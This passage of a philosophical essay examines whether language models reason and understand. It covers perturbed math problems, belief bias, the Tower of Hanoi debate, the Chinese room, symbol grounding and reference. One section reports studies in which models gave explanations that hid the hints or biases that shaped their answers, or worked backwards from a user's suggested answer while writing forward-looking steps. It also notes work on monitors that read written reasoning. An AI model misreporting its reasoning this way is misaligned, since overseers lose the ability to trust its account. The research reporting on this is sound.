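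The table also describes the logical rules as "built-in". A language model could have such rules even though nobody writes them into it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum count a rule as built in if the system would follow it whenever its states fit the rule and nothing interfered, and training could produce a network like that. It's less clear whether a network's vectors have parts arranged like those of a sentence.

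### What happens when the problem changes

If a model answers by association, changing a familiar problem should make it less accurate. In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple added irrelevant remarks to school word problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis. The remarks lowered accuracy by about 17 percentage points for OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, and by about 65 for the worst-affected model.

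Children do this too. Around 1980, French researchers told 97 primary school pupils that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. Seventy-six of them combined the numbers to produce an age. The pupils had a procedure for adding that works whatever the numbers count, but they used it where it didn't apply, seemingly out of a habit triggered by seeing numbers in a school problem. The model that subtracts five kiwis may be making the same kind of mistake, so a failure like this doesn't show that every step was associative.

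Harder problems give a similar result. Aryan Gulati and colleagues (2025) took problems from the Putnam, an American university mathematics contest, and changed the variables and constants. o1-preview solved 42% of the full set of originals, and its accuracy was about 20 points lower on the altered problems than on the matching originals. Some of its success must have come from familiarity with the originals, but remembering them can't explain the altered problems it solved.

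Both experiments used models from 2024. Millière and Buckner note that models able to solve advanced mathematics problems could still fail variations on trick questions such as whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. A model that has seen the classic version many times may answer "they weigh the same" even when the weights differ.

### Believable conclusions

How people judge an argument's logic also depends on its subject. In a 1983 study, Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard asked people whether conclusions followed from premises. One argument was that no addictive things are inexpensive and some cigarettes are inexpensive, so some addictive things are not cigarettes. Most people accept this argument. Its conclusion is true but doesn't follow, since the premises would also hold if the only addictive things were expensive cigarettes.

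| Argument | Share of people who accepted it |
|---|---|
| Valid, believable conclusion | 89% |
| Valid, unbelievable conclusion | 56% |
| Invalid, believable conclusion | 71% |
| Invalid, unbelievable conclusion | 10% |

On average, people were 32 percentage points more likely to accept an argument when it was valid, but whether they found its conclusion believable had a larger effect, 47 points.

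Familiar content can also help. In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox gave 40 people four cards, each with a drink on one side and the drinker's age on the other, and asked which cards they had to turn over to check that beer drinkers were over 19. The right choice is the beer card and the card showing an underage drinker, and 29 people chose correctly. None of the 40 solved a version with the same logic but with letters and numbers.

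Language models show these effects too. Millière and Buckner report that Andrew Lampinen and colleagues tested models on tasks including syllogisms and the card task, and found that the models were more accurate when the logical answer was also believable. The models were also less confident on the problems that took people longer. GPT-4's trouble with ciphers whose solutions were improbable sentences is a related effect.

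Some defenders of language models conclude that content effects don't stop models from reasoning, since they don't stop people. This answers the claim that reasoners must ignore content. But a system that judged only believability would also do better when belief and logic agree, so the informative cases are those where they conflict. People accepted unbelievable conclusions far more often when they were valid than when they were invalid, which belief alone can't explain, and a model has to pass the same test.

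There is also evidence that logic isn't always a weaker influence on people than belief. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum cite an experiment in which people judged either whether a simple conclusion followed or whether it was believable. When logic and believability conflicted, people judged believability more slowly and less accurately, but their judgments of logic hardly suffered. People seem to make very simple deductions automatically and to rely on belief when the argument gets hard.

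### The Illusion of Thinking

*The Illusion of Thinking*, published in June 2025 by Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, tested reasoning models on puzzles that could be made harder one step at a time. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 7 for three discs and 1,023 for ten. The other puzzles involved swapping coloured checkers, rearranging stacks of blocks, and getting pairs of people across a river in a small boat.

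The researchers compared models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 with versions that don't write out long reasoning before answering. The ordinary versions did as well or better on the easiest puzzles, and the reasoning versions did better on harder ones. Beyond a certain puzzle size, neither kind solved any. Near that point the reasoning models began to write less, though they had room to write more. Giving them the procedure for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help. Many readers took these results to show that the models weren't reasoning at all.

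Critics soon found problems with the design. Alex Lawsen wrote a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which named Claude as co-author and which he later described as partly a joke. He pointed out that the river puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet Apple had counted the models' failure to solve these versions as errors. He also objected that long answers wouldn't fit in the space allowed, and reported that models could write a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi for fifteen discs.

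The objection about space is only partly right. If writing down a move takes around ten tokens, fifteen discs need some 330,000 tokens, far above the limit of 64,000, but ten discs need only about 10,000, and the models were already failing at ten. A better explanation may be that small errors add up, so that accuracy on the whole puzzle collapses even though the model's ability to make a single move hasn't changed. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would complete seven discs in 88% of attempts, ten discs in 36% and twelve in under 2%.

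Slips don't explain every failure, however. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably solved the Tower of Hanoi with five discs, which takes 31 moves, but failed the river puzzle with three pairs, which can be solved in 11. The Tower of Hanoi is in many programming textbooks, so familiarity probably helped. When Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the tests in July 2025, models still had trouble at around eight discs, even when allowed to solve the puzzle in stages. They solved river puzzles with more than 100 pairs when the puzzles had a solution.

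Later systems have handled much longer tasks. In September 2025 Akshit Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total by looking up and adding one number after another, and GPT-5 carried out more than 1,000 steps in a single answer. In November Elliot Meyerson and colleagues solved the Tower of Hanoi with twenty discs, which takes over a million moves, without an error. They asked a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, for one move at a time and took a vote among several answers. Because they supplied the procedure, the result shows that a model can apply a rule reliably, but not that it can find one. The long proofs of 2026 that Lean accepted are better evidence of both abilities, although a model may use such a checker to catch its mistakes along the way.

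Under the Taking Condition, these scores matter little, because the models wouldn't count as reasoning whatever they scored. On the other accounts, the collapse is evidence that the models lack a general procedure only if slips in execution can't explain it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum allow that a system can have a rule and still break it when memory runs out or another process interferes. People who understand the Tower of Hanoi perfectly would also make mistakes if they had to dictate 1,023 moves.

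### Rules inside the network

Scores don't settle this, so it helps to look at the steps themselves. Millière and Buckner describe work by Yiwei Wu and colleagues, who trained a transformer on short programs with variables. A program might set a to 5, b to a, c to 8 and d to b, and the network then has to give the value of d. To do this, it must follow the chain from d to b to a and ignore c.

Early in training, the network relied on shortcuts. Later it developed a mechanism that passes information along the chain from one position to another, and interventions on its internal states confirmed that its answers depended on this mechanism. The mechanism works for any variable names and values, so the step clearly doesn't depend on content. It meets both Shea's condition and the minimal condition. Whether it is also a bare inferential transition depends on whether the network's states have sentence-like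 parts and how reliably the mechanism works in unusual cases.

That network learned only from programs. Millière and Buckner report that Geonhee Kim and colleagues studied models trained on ordinary text and found a circuit for syllogisms that works regardless of subject but can be overridden by knowledge stored elsewhere in the model. Given the premises that all birds have scales and penguins are birds, such a model might still answer that penguins have feathers, even with the right conclusion available. In a 2025 study, Marco Valentino and colleagues adjusted models' internal states so that the believability of the content influenced their answers less, which raised accuracy on formal reasoning by up to 15 percentage points.

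This is close to what Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum call a performance error, where a second system interrupts one that was following its rule. People do something similar when they reject a valid argument because they don't believe its conclusion. But we can excuse the error this way only because researchers found the circuit separately. Otherwise, anyone could explain away any wrong answer by supposing that something had interrupted a hidden rule.

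### When the written reasoning isn't the real reasoning

A language model's chain of thought may not describe what produced its answer, even if it contains words like "therefore". In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the rough size of the total while another computed its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described carrying the one, the method taught in schools.

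In a more troubling case from the same study, a user asked the model for a calculation too hard for it to do internally and suggested an answer. The model worked backwards from that answer to find an intermediate step that would lead to it. Its written steps seem to run from premises to conclusion, even though the model started from the conclusion. No account here would count that as inferring the answer, but the model did work out which step would fit.

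Researchers can measure how often a model's explanation leaves out something that influenced its answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues biased models towards particular answers, either with worked examples in which the correct option was always (A) or with a user's suggestion of a wrong answer. The suggestions lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points, and the worked examples by less. Only one of 426 explanations supporting a biased answer mentioned the influence. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions and measured how often reasoning models mentioned the hints they used. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

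A model can even reach the right answer when its intermediate steps are wrong. Kaya Stechly and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to solve mazes, using records of a search algorithm as the intermediate text. Some models trained on the correct records reached right answers through invalid steps. Others trained on records from unrelated mazes did about as well, and sometimes did better on unfamiliar mazes. Millière and Buckner conclude that such intermediate text may not be reliable evidence of reasoning.

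Jacob Pfau and colleagues found in 2024 that a specially trained transformer could solve certain problems if it printed a row of dots before its answer, and failed without them. Each extra token, even a meaningless one, gives the network another position at which to compute. But dots can't hold partial results. If each step of a problem depends on the result of the one before, and there are too many steps for a single pass, the written tokens have to carry information forward, though readers might misunderstand how they do it.

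This suggests that the text is more trustworthy when the model needs it to do the task. In 2025 Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave models tasks hard enough to require written reasoning, and found that the models had great difficulty hiding what they were doing from a monitor that read the reasoning. A direct test of whether a model uses a written step is to change that step and see whether the answer changes.

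On Shea's account, and on accounts that require only bare inferential transitions, an inaccurate chain of thought does not prove that a model isn't reasoning. The model may be using a general procedure that the text doesn't show, as Haiku does when it adds 36 and 59. The inaccuracy is a bigger problem for anyone who treats a written "therefore" as evidence that the model meets the Taking Condition. If the model would have given the same answer without that line, the line is not evidence that it took its premises to support its conclusion.

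### Whether people do better

People's explanations of their own choices can be just as unreliable. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. The share choosing each pair rose from left to right: 12%, 17%, 31% and 40%. No one gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice when asked. In a 1976 experiment on the abstract card task, Evans and Peter Wason told people that a particular choice of cards was correct and asked them to explain why. People gave confident explanations even when the choice was wrong.

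So models that mention a hint a quarter of the time don't look worse than people when the influence is subtle. The comparison isn't quite fair, since a hint in the text is easier to notice than the position of a stocking. Both also give more accurate reports when they describe the steps of a hard problem as they work. The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that what people say while solving a problem is much more trustworthy than their later explanations. Someone doing long division on paper, for example, uses the figures they write down.

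Boghossian can accept the stockings result, because choosing by position was never reasoning. Quick inferences are harder for his account. If taking the premises to support the conclusion is tacit, a person may do it and still explain the inference wrongly. A false explanation therefore can't rule out such taking in a person or in a model, and the only remaining reason to exclude the model is that we don't hold it responsible.

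## The Chinese room and the argument that text alone cannot give meaning

You can apply a rule of inference without knowing what the words mean. For example, from "all blickets have daxes" and "zups are blickets", you can conclude that zups have daxes. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) argued that a computer never knows what its symbols mean, because a program only matches and moves them according to their shapes.

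His target was a program that Roger Schank's group at Yale had written to answer questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets one burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, a program like Schank's could answer "no", even though the story doesn't include that detail, because it had a stored description, or script, of what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers claimed that such programs literally understood the stories.

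Searle imagines himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He knows no Chinese and can tell the characters apart only by shape. The rules tell him how to match characters in one batch with characters in another, and which characters to send out in response to the third batch. The people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions, though he doesn't know this. Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He also answers questions about stories in English, and to the people outside, the two sets of answers look equally good. But he understands the English stories and not a word of the Chinese ones. Searle concludes that Schank's computer understands nothing of its stories either, because it has nothing that he lacks when he handles the Chinese.

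Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, set out the argument in numbered steps, which come to this:

1. Programs are formal. Their rules pick out symbols by shape and ignore what they mean.
2. Minds have contents. A thought about an election is about the election.
3. Form by itself is not enough for content.
4. So running a program is not, by itself, enough for having a mind.

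The story of the room supports the third premise. The conclusion is narrower than many people assume, because Searle rejects only what he calls strong AI, the view that the right program guarantees a mind whatever runs it, even a computer made of old beer cans and powered by windmills. He says that machines can think, since brains are machines, and he leaves open whether silicon chips could. In 2010 he said his conclusion was also about consciousness, but the premises above concern only content, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* notes that the 1980 argument doesn't directly support a conclusion about consciousness.

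### The man and the system

The most common objection, called the systems reply, is that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole system of man, rules, scratch paper and stored symbols does. This reply doesn't dispute the premises about programs and minds. It challenges the support for the third premise, that form isn't enough for meaning, because the man's ignorance shows this only if nothing else in the room could understand Chinese.

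Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and symbols, do every step in his head and work outdoors. The man would then contain the whole system but still wouldn't know that any of the symbols stood for hamburgers, so Searle concludes that the system doesn't understand either.

This doesn't follow, because something inside a person can do what the person can't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Jack Copeland replies that parts of our brains solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, though most of us couldn't solve them ourselves. David Cole adds that if someone asked the room in Chinese how tall it was or what it had for breakfast, the answers wouldn't be Searle's. A program that also took questions in Korean might answer those as a different person, one who denied knowing any Chinese. So if running the program creates any understanding,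 it belongs to someone other than the man. Cole also imagines that each of his own neurons is conscious and thinks only in Chinese. Together they would still produce someone who understood English, though they would find that hard to believe.

Searle replies that the only reason to believe in this extra mind is that the answers are good, and whether good answers prove understanding is the question at issue. He adds that a stomach also processes information under some description, so we'd have to say it understands too. The comparison is weak, since no stomach answers questions about a new story. But he is right that the systems reply gives no independent reason to think the room understands. The reply shows that the man's ignorance doesn't prove the third premise, but it doesn't show that the premise is false.

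### Adding a body or copying a brain

Another objection is that a computer could understand if it were put in a robot with a camera and limbs, so that it could see hamburgers as well as exchange symbols for them. Searle points out that anyone who makes this robot reply has accepted that a program alone is not enough for understanding. He argues that the robot wouldn't understand either. If the man were inside it, some of the symbols he received would come from the camera and some he sent out would move the arms, but he wouldn't know this and would understand no more than before.

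Here too Searle reasons from what the man knows to what the robot knows. On a theory like Dretske's, learning could make a state inside the robot be about hamburgers without anyone inside being aware of it. So accepting the robot reply means giving up on strong AI, but the reply offers a plausible way for a computer to understand. Its supporters include Jerry Fodor and Daniel Dennett, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

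The brain-simulator reply is an objection to the third premise. Its defenders imagine a program that copies every neuron firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker who is reading a story, and ask why the speaker understands if the program doesn't. Searle answers by imagining that the man operates a system of water pipes, in which each connection stands for a synapse. The man looks up which valves to turn, and after all the right "firings" a Chinese answer comes out. Searle argues that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. In his view, the simulation copies the pattern of the firings but leaves out what matters, the brain's power to cause mental states. He later compared it to a simulation of digestion, which can't digest a pizza.

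The pipes are less convincing than the original room. In the early eighteenth century, Gottfried Leibniz imagined enlarging a thinking machine to the size of a mill and walking inside, where he would find only parts pushing on other parts. We would find the same in an enlarged brain, and we know that brains understand. The comparison with pizza also assumes that understanding is like digestion, which is what it should prove. Simulated digestion doesn't digest the pizza, but a simulated calculator really does calculate, because all it has to produce is an answer. Whether people accept that the pipes understand will depend on whether they think understanding is more like calculation or digestion, so this reply doesn't settle the question.

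### How Searle defends the third premise

Churchland and Churchland (1990), in *Could a Machine Think?*, object that the premise that form isn't enough for content already carries "90 percent of the weight" of the conclusion. They offer a parallel argument set in the 1860s, when James Clerk Maxwell had just suggested that light consists of electromagnetic waves. A man in a dark room pumps a magnet up and down, which makes electromagnetic waves. The room stays pitch-black, so he concludes that such waves can't be enough for light. But his waves oscillate too slowly to be visible, by a factor of about 10¹⁵. What someone finds inconceivable in such an unusual situation is poor evidence about what light or meaning consists of.

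Searle answers that physicists explain light by what electromagnetic waves cause, whereas symbols considered purely as symbols cause nothing except the next step of the program. He attributes any other effect, such as the heat a computer gives off, to the hardware. This is a fair reply to someone who thinks an abstract program has a mind. But supporters of strong AI attribute minds only to running programs, and the structure of a running program determines which physical states cause which others.

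Searle also has a better argument for the premise, one that doesn't depend on what the man knows. He imagines getting bored and treating the Chinese symbols as chess moves, while someone watching through the window reads them as stock-market predictions. Nothing in the shapes of the symbols makes one reading right and the others wrong. In practice, a chess reading of a long conversation would soon break down unless someone kept adjusting it. But if two subjects had exactly the same structure, form alone couldn't determine which one the symbols were about. For example, if you swapped "left" and "right" in every sentence of a language, along with any other words that depend on them, all the connections between sentences would stay the same.

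Choi, whose measure of intelligence appeared earlier, denies the third premise for any subject in which someone can specify the correct outputs. Choi argues that meaning in such a subject consists of choosing the right functions and putting them in the right order, and that correct outputs require nothing else. For example, "The cat sat on the coffee" has a wrong word, and "The mat sat on the cat" has its words in the wrong order. Multiplying large numbers requires splitting them into digits, adding, carrying and accumulating, and the answer is wrong if a step is missing or out of place.

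Searle could accept all of that, since he stipulates that the room's answers are excellent. He denies that excellent answers amount to meaning, and Choi defines meaning so that they do. Choi also scores an output's "contextuality" as 1/K, where K is the length of the shortest program that produces it from the outputs before it, and argues that a high score covers both correctness and independence from unrelated outputs. But a machine that prints the same thousand random digits over and over would score extremely well, even though the digits aren't about anything. From the second round on, each output is almost completely predictable from the earlier ones, and no unrelated output helps to predict it.

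Choi could reply that no subject has been specified in which those digits are correct. He says that an arrangement has meaning only together with a specified subject, since 1 + 1 = 0 is correct in some systems of arithmetic and wrong in the usual one. But then someone or something has to specify the subject. If the users do, the meaning is derived from them, which is what Searle says about computers. Choi may be right that we can build and judge useful systems without settling this question, but he hasn't refuted the premise as Searle meant it.

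### Networks without a rulebook

Programmers wrote the rulebook in Searle's room, but nobody writes the rules inside a language model. Churchland and Churchland argue that neural networks escape his argument because they turn one list of numbers into another instead of manipulating symbols by rules. Searle replies that a serial machine can do any computation a parallel one can, and that most neural networks run on ordinary computers. He also imagines a Chinese gym full of English speakers who each do the work of one unit in a network. Together they give correct answers in Chinese, but none of them understands any Chinese.

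The Chinese room had precursors. In a 1961 story by the Soviet writer Anatoly Mickevich, 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium pass binary numbers to one another for four hours. The next day they learn that they translated a sentence from Portuguese. In 1978 Ned Block imagined the whole population of China imitating a brain by telephone.

Churchland and Churchland object that no neuron understands English either. They add that a fair copy of a brain would need at least 10¹⁴ people, or the populations of more than 10,000 Earths. In their view, if anyone did assemble one, we should expect it to think. Their objection is a version of the systems reply and has the same strengths and weaknesses.

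Searle is right that a language model is a program in his sense. The man could run LLaMa-3.1-405B with a pencil, given its 405 billion weights and instructions for multiplying and adding. At about two operations per weight and one operation a second, each token would take him roughly 26,000 years, but Searle doesn't think speed matters.

More importantly, this man would be less able to notice any meaning than the man in the original room, who at least handles the Chinese characters. The man with the pencil spends nearly all his time on intermediate numbers, and a feature like the one for the Golden Gate Bridge is a pattern across thousands of them. His failure to notice it would be very weak evidence that it wasn't there.

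A defender of the model could even accept all of Searle's premises. On Dretske's theory, what the feature is about depends on its history and its link to the world, neither of which is part of the formal program. The program alone would then not be enough for meaning, as Searle says, but a trained network also has that history and link. This seems the strongest reply on behalf of neural networks, although it is only as good as Dretske's theory, and Searle would reject it.

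### Do fluent models refute the argument?

In Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things*, Robert Wright claims that language models refute the Chinese room argument. Searle held that computers have syntax but no semantics, and Wright replies that a language model places every word in a space where nearby words have similar meanings. In his simplified example, the axes are deadliness and speed, with a rattlesnake at (8, 3), a tiger at (10, 10) and a scorpion at (5, 2). The rattlesnake is about 3.2 units from the scorpion and 7.3 from the tiger. A real model uses thousands of dimensions and learns them in training. Wright thinks Searle's room has only rules for turning one string of symbols into another, and no such space.

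That isn't quite true of Searle's original room. The first batch of Chinese writing was a script that encoded how restaurants work, and Searle says his argument applies to "whatever purely formal principles you put into the computer". Searle could add the coordinates to the rulebook, and to the man they would only be more marks on paper. Wright labels the axes "deadliness" and "speed", but the network has only numbers, and someone still has to explain why one of them is about deadliness.

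Wright anticipates this and points out that many models now take images as well as text, so someone can point a phone at an apple and the model will name it and suggest desserts. But this is the robot reply, which Searle had already answered by supposing that the man in the room receives the camera's input as more symbols. That answer seems to fail, but if it does, it already failed in 1980, before there were any language models.

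Wright makes a stronger case when he proposes to set consciousness aside and ask whether a model uses structures that work like the brain structures that matter for understanding. Researchers can investigate that question, and a learned map of meanings is some evidence that a model uses such structures.

### The dictionary and the octopus

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked whether you could learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Looking up one character would only lead you to other characters. Someone who already speaks another language might decipher it, as codebreakers have deciphered ancient scripts, because they know what people tend to write about. But a learner with no first language would go from character to character without ever learning what any of them meant. Millière and Buckner note that a model trained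 only on text seems to be in that learner's position.

Harnad's solution was to connect some words directly to perception and define the others in terms of them. If you can recognise horses and stripes, you can learn what a zebra is from the description "a horse with stripes", even if you've never seen one. In 2016 he and his colleagues calculated that about 1% of the words in a dictionary would be enough to define the rest. A learner therefore needs only a little direct contact with the world, but a model trained only on text has none.

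Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar argument about language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They imagine two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at spotting patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

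The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends plans for a coconut catapult, it can reply "Great idea!" without being able to build one, because B has often said such things. Then an angry bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to defend herself. The octopus doesn't know what bears or sticks are, so it can't work out a useful answer.

Bender and Koller define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is what someone intends to communicate by it. On their account, understanding e means recovering i. The octopus in their thought experiment receives only the expressions, and they argue that it could not recover the pairs from those alone, however clever it is.

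### What text can carry

Unlike the octopus, which listened to two people on islands that apparently had no bears, a language model is trained on text written by millions of people, including advice on bear attacks. When Bender and Koller gave the bear request to GPT-2, a model from 2019, its replies were useless. The writer Gwern Branwen tried GPT-3 soon afterwards and got much better advice, and current models answer such requests easily.

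This is evidence against the prediction that systems trained on text will fail when someone needs practical help. Bender and Koller had replied that there are always new situations that no text covers, so a well-known example is a weak test. A better test would be to describe a home-made catapult with an unusual fault and ask the model how to fix it. But even a perfect score wouldn't refute their claim about meaning, because they base it on how the model learned rather than how it performs.

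Text also reflects the world it describes. In 2009 Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan estimated where American cities are from how often newspapers mentioned their names together. This worked because people tend to write about nearby cities together. Similar reasoning applies to Bender and Koller's pairs of expressions and intentions. What people intend affects which expressions they write, so the expressions carry information about the intentions. That doesn't mean the pairs can be fully recovered from text, but it weakens the claim that text contains nothing to learn them from.

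In 2022 Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested whether a model could connect such structure to something outside ordinary text. They showed GPT-3 a few small grids of typed characters, each with a marker in one place and a label such as "left" or "north", and then asked it to label new grids. It often chose the right direction word. It could also do this when they rotated all the directions by the same angle, but not when they assigned the labels at random. So it seems to have learned from text how directions relate to one another, and to have needed only a few examples to match them to a new grid.

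This suggests a milder version of the dictionary problem. A model can learn most of the structure of a subject from text, and a little contact with the world can then establish what that structure refers to. If "left" and "right" are perfectly interchangeable in text, a model can't learn which is which by reading, but a single example might be enough.

### Meaning as a concept's role

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill deny that the model needs even that contact. According to Millière and Buckner, the two point to meaningful concepts such as justice, which has no clear object in the world, and the perpetual motion machine, which can't exist. They hold that these concepts get their meaning from their role among other concepts. A perpetual motion machine, for example, is something that would run forever without fuel, that inventors keep proposing and that physics rules out. People write with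 such connections in mind, so a model can learn them from text.

Harnad could reply that these words have meaning only because we define them using words like "machine" and "fuel", which we learned from experience. So they show only that some words don't need their own contact with the world. Piantadosi and Hill need the stronger claim that roles alone can give meaning throughout the network, which contradicts Searle's third premise. Millière and Buckner describe several problems with this claim.

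- If a word's meaning depends on its connections to everything else, changing one belief may change every meaning. Two people who disagree about whether whales are fish would then mean different things by "whale" and couldn't really disagree. Supporters can say that similar roles are close enough, but then have to say how similar.
- Roles connect "it is raining" to "the streets are wet", but it's hard to see how they could determine what would make either sentence true.
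- Ned Block, who developed a version of the view, questioned whether a role is itself a meaning or only helps to determine one. His roles also ran from perception to action, which a model trained only on text lacks in any straightforward sense.
- Statistical connections may not be the right kind. Someone who says that Ann owes Bob money but has no obligation to pay it has made a mistake. Someone who follows "Ann owes Bob" with an unexpected word like "tulips" has only said something improbable.

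Experiments can help with the last of these, because they can show whether a state takes part in inferences. In the 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jack Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model activated features for Texas and answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, it answered "Sacramento". The model therefore used the Texas features to get from the city to the state and then to its capital, so the features did more than accompany certain words. The concept of Texas plays a similar role, among others, in a person's thinking. The experiment doesn't explain why the features are about the real Texas and not some other structure of the same shape, so the chess and stock-market readings remain the hardest problem for this view.

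### What would follow if the arguments worked

If the Chinese room argument is sound, neither perfect conversation nor running a particular program would prove that a system understands. But a given model might still understand because of something besides its program, and Searle says he hasn't tried to prove that computers can't think. Behaviour would also remain useful evidence, as it does after Block's argument, because nobody could actually hold such a conversation by following the rules by hand.

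To conclude that no current model understands, you'd also need to show that understanding requires some causal power that brains have and computers lack. Searle argues only that anything with a mind must have causal powers at least equal to those by which brains cause minds. Churchland and Churchland point out that he can't mean all the brain's powers, since these include irrelevant ones such as smelling bad when it rots. Searle doesn't say which powers are relevant, so experiments would have to identify them.

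If the arguments of Harnad and of Bender and Koller are sound, a model trained only on text doesn't understand its words, however well it uses them. But the arguments don't show this about models that also learn from images or from the results of their actions, as many now do. Searle thought adding a camera would make no difference, whereas Harnad thought a connection to the senses would solve the problem, so a sceptic can't simply combine their arguments.

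The case against models trained only on text also has a weakness, because it assumes that a speaker's words connect to the world only through that speaker's own experience. We can all talk about Napoleon, though nobody alive has met him.

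## Whether a model's words refer and whether it has beliefs

The philosopher Saul Kripke explained in *Naming and Necessity* (1980) how we can refer to people we have never met. Someone first attaches a name to a person or thing, in a kind of baptism, or introduces the name with a description. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), for example, gives the name "Alfred" to the first person to buy a copy of the book. Other people pick the name up from its first users and pass it on. Your use of "Napoleon" refers to Napoleon because it belongs to a chain of uses that leads back to him, even if you know nothing about the chain.

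On an older view, a name refers to whoever fits the speaker's beliefs. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, test this view with the example of Luke, a logic student whose only belief about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano comes from one sentence he read: "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." Kurt Gödel actually proved it. If Luke repeats the sentence, he is obviously saying something false about Peano. But the older view implies that he is saying something true about Gödel, because Gödel is the person who fits Luke's belief.

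Hilary Putnam made a similar argument about ordinary nouns in 1975. He imagined a Twin Earth whose rivers contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but is a different chemical, XYZ. Before anyone on either planet knows chemistry, people on both have the same beliefs about what they call "water", yet the word refers to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth. Putnam also pointed out that the many people who can't tell an elm from a beech still mean beeches when they say "beech", because they defer to people who know the difference.

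### Does a model belong to the chain?

Suppose ants crawling through sand happen to leave a trail that reads "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The ants haven't made a mistake about Peano, because nothing connects their trail to him. Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether a language model that prints this sentence is more like the ants or more like Luke.

They think the model may well be like Luke, because it learned "Peano" from text written by people whose use of the name traces back to Peano. This also bears on Searle's worry that the same symbols could describe a chess game or the stock market. A text's history can settle which of these it is about, even though its form can't, and on Kripke's view a speaker doesn't need access to that history.

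Mandelkern and Linzen argue that whether a model's words refer depends on whether the model belongs to our linguistic community, and that its ordinary use of language is some evidence that it does. They don't claim to have proved that the words refer, and they leave open whether the model itself, as opposed to its words, refers to anything.

Kripke added a condition that makes the comparison with Luke harder. Someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. If you hear "Napoleon" and decide to give the name to your pet aardvark, you've started a new chain. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the intention can't be very demanding, since most speakers couldn't describe it. They know of no clear argument either way about whether a model can have such an intention.

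### The argument that the outputs mean nothing

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, offer an argument that it can't.

1. Words have a particular meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has suitable intentions and beliefs.
2. Language models have no such intentions or beliefs.
3. So their outputs have no meaning.

They support the first premise with the example of a woman named Sita, who sees something in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it's a cricket bat, so they take her to mean the cricket bat. Most people would still judge that she said something false. Her intention therefore helps to determine what she said, even when every listener understands her differently.

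Other words work similarly. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", "she" and "her" could each refer to either woman. "Malik is quite tall" may be true of a 130-centimetre boy if the speaker is comparing him with other five-year-olds, but not if the comparison is with adults. Hattiangadi and Schoubye then extend the point to all words. Any sound could have meant anything, so a speaker has to adopt one set of conventions. Someone who says "There is something in the boot" may mean footwear or the luggage compartment of a car, depending on which variety of English they are speaking.

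The intention needn't be conscious. It's enough if Sita's thought about a flying mammal causes her to say "bat".

The examples support the general claim only weakly. If nothing settles who "she" is, that sentence has no definite meaning, but "Maya" could still refer to someone. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also allow that Sita could overhear the remark about the bat and report it without knowing which kind of bat the speaker meant. Her report would then mean whatever the speaker meant. So a word can sometimes get its meaning from someone else's intention, though they think this is rare and that Sita must still intend to defer to the speaker.

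They give several reasons for the second premise. Software splits text into tokens that often don't match units of meaning. The token "bat" gets the same vector whether the text is about animals or sport. Training teaches the network to predict tokens, and the same design can process proteins or brain scans. When someone asks Sita the way from Jackson Heights to New York University, she uses her memories of these places, but a model has only statistics about which tokens occur together.

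The claim about "bat" is true only of a token's initial vector, which attention then adjusts to the context. The experiment with Dallas, Texas and Austin also showed that models store more than which tokens occur together.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe an implicit intention as a connection from an inner representation to behaviour. If a state that represents flying mammals causes a model to print "bat", the model seems to meet that description. They would deny that the state represents flying mammals, because vectors can have infinitely many interpretations. In that case, the second premise depends on whether any state of a network can be about the world, which facts about tokens don't settle.

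### Meaning without the speaker's intention

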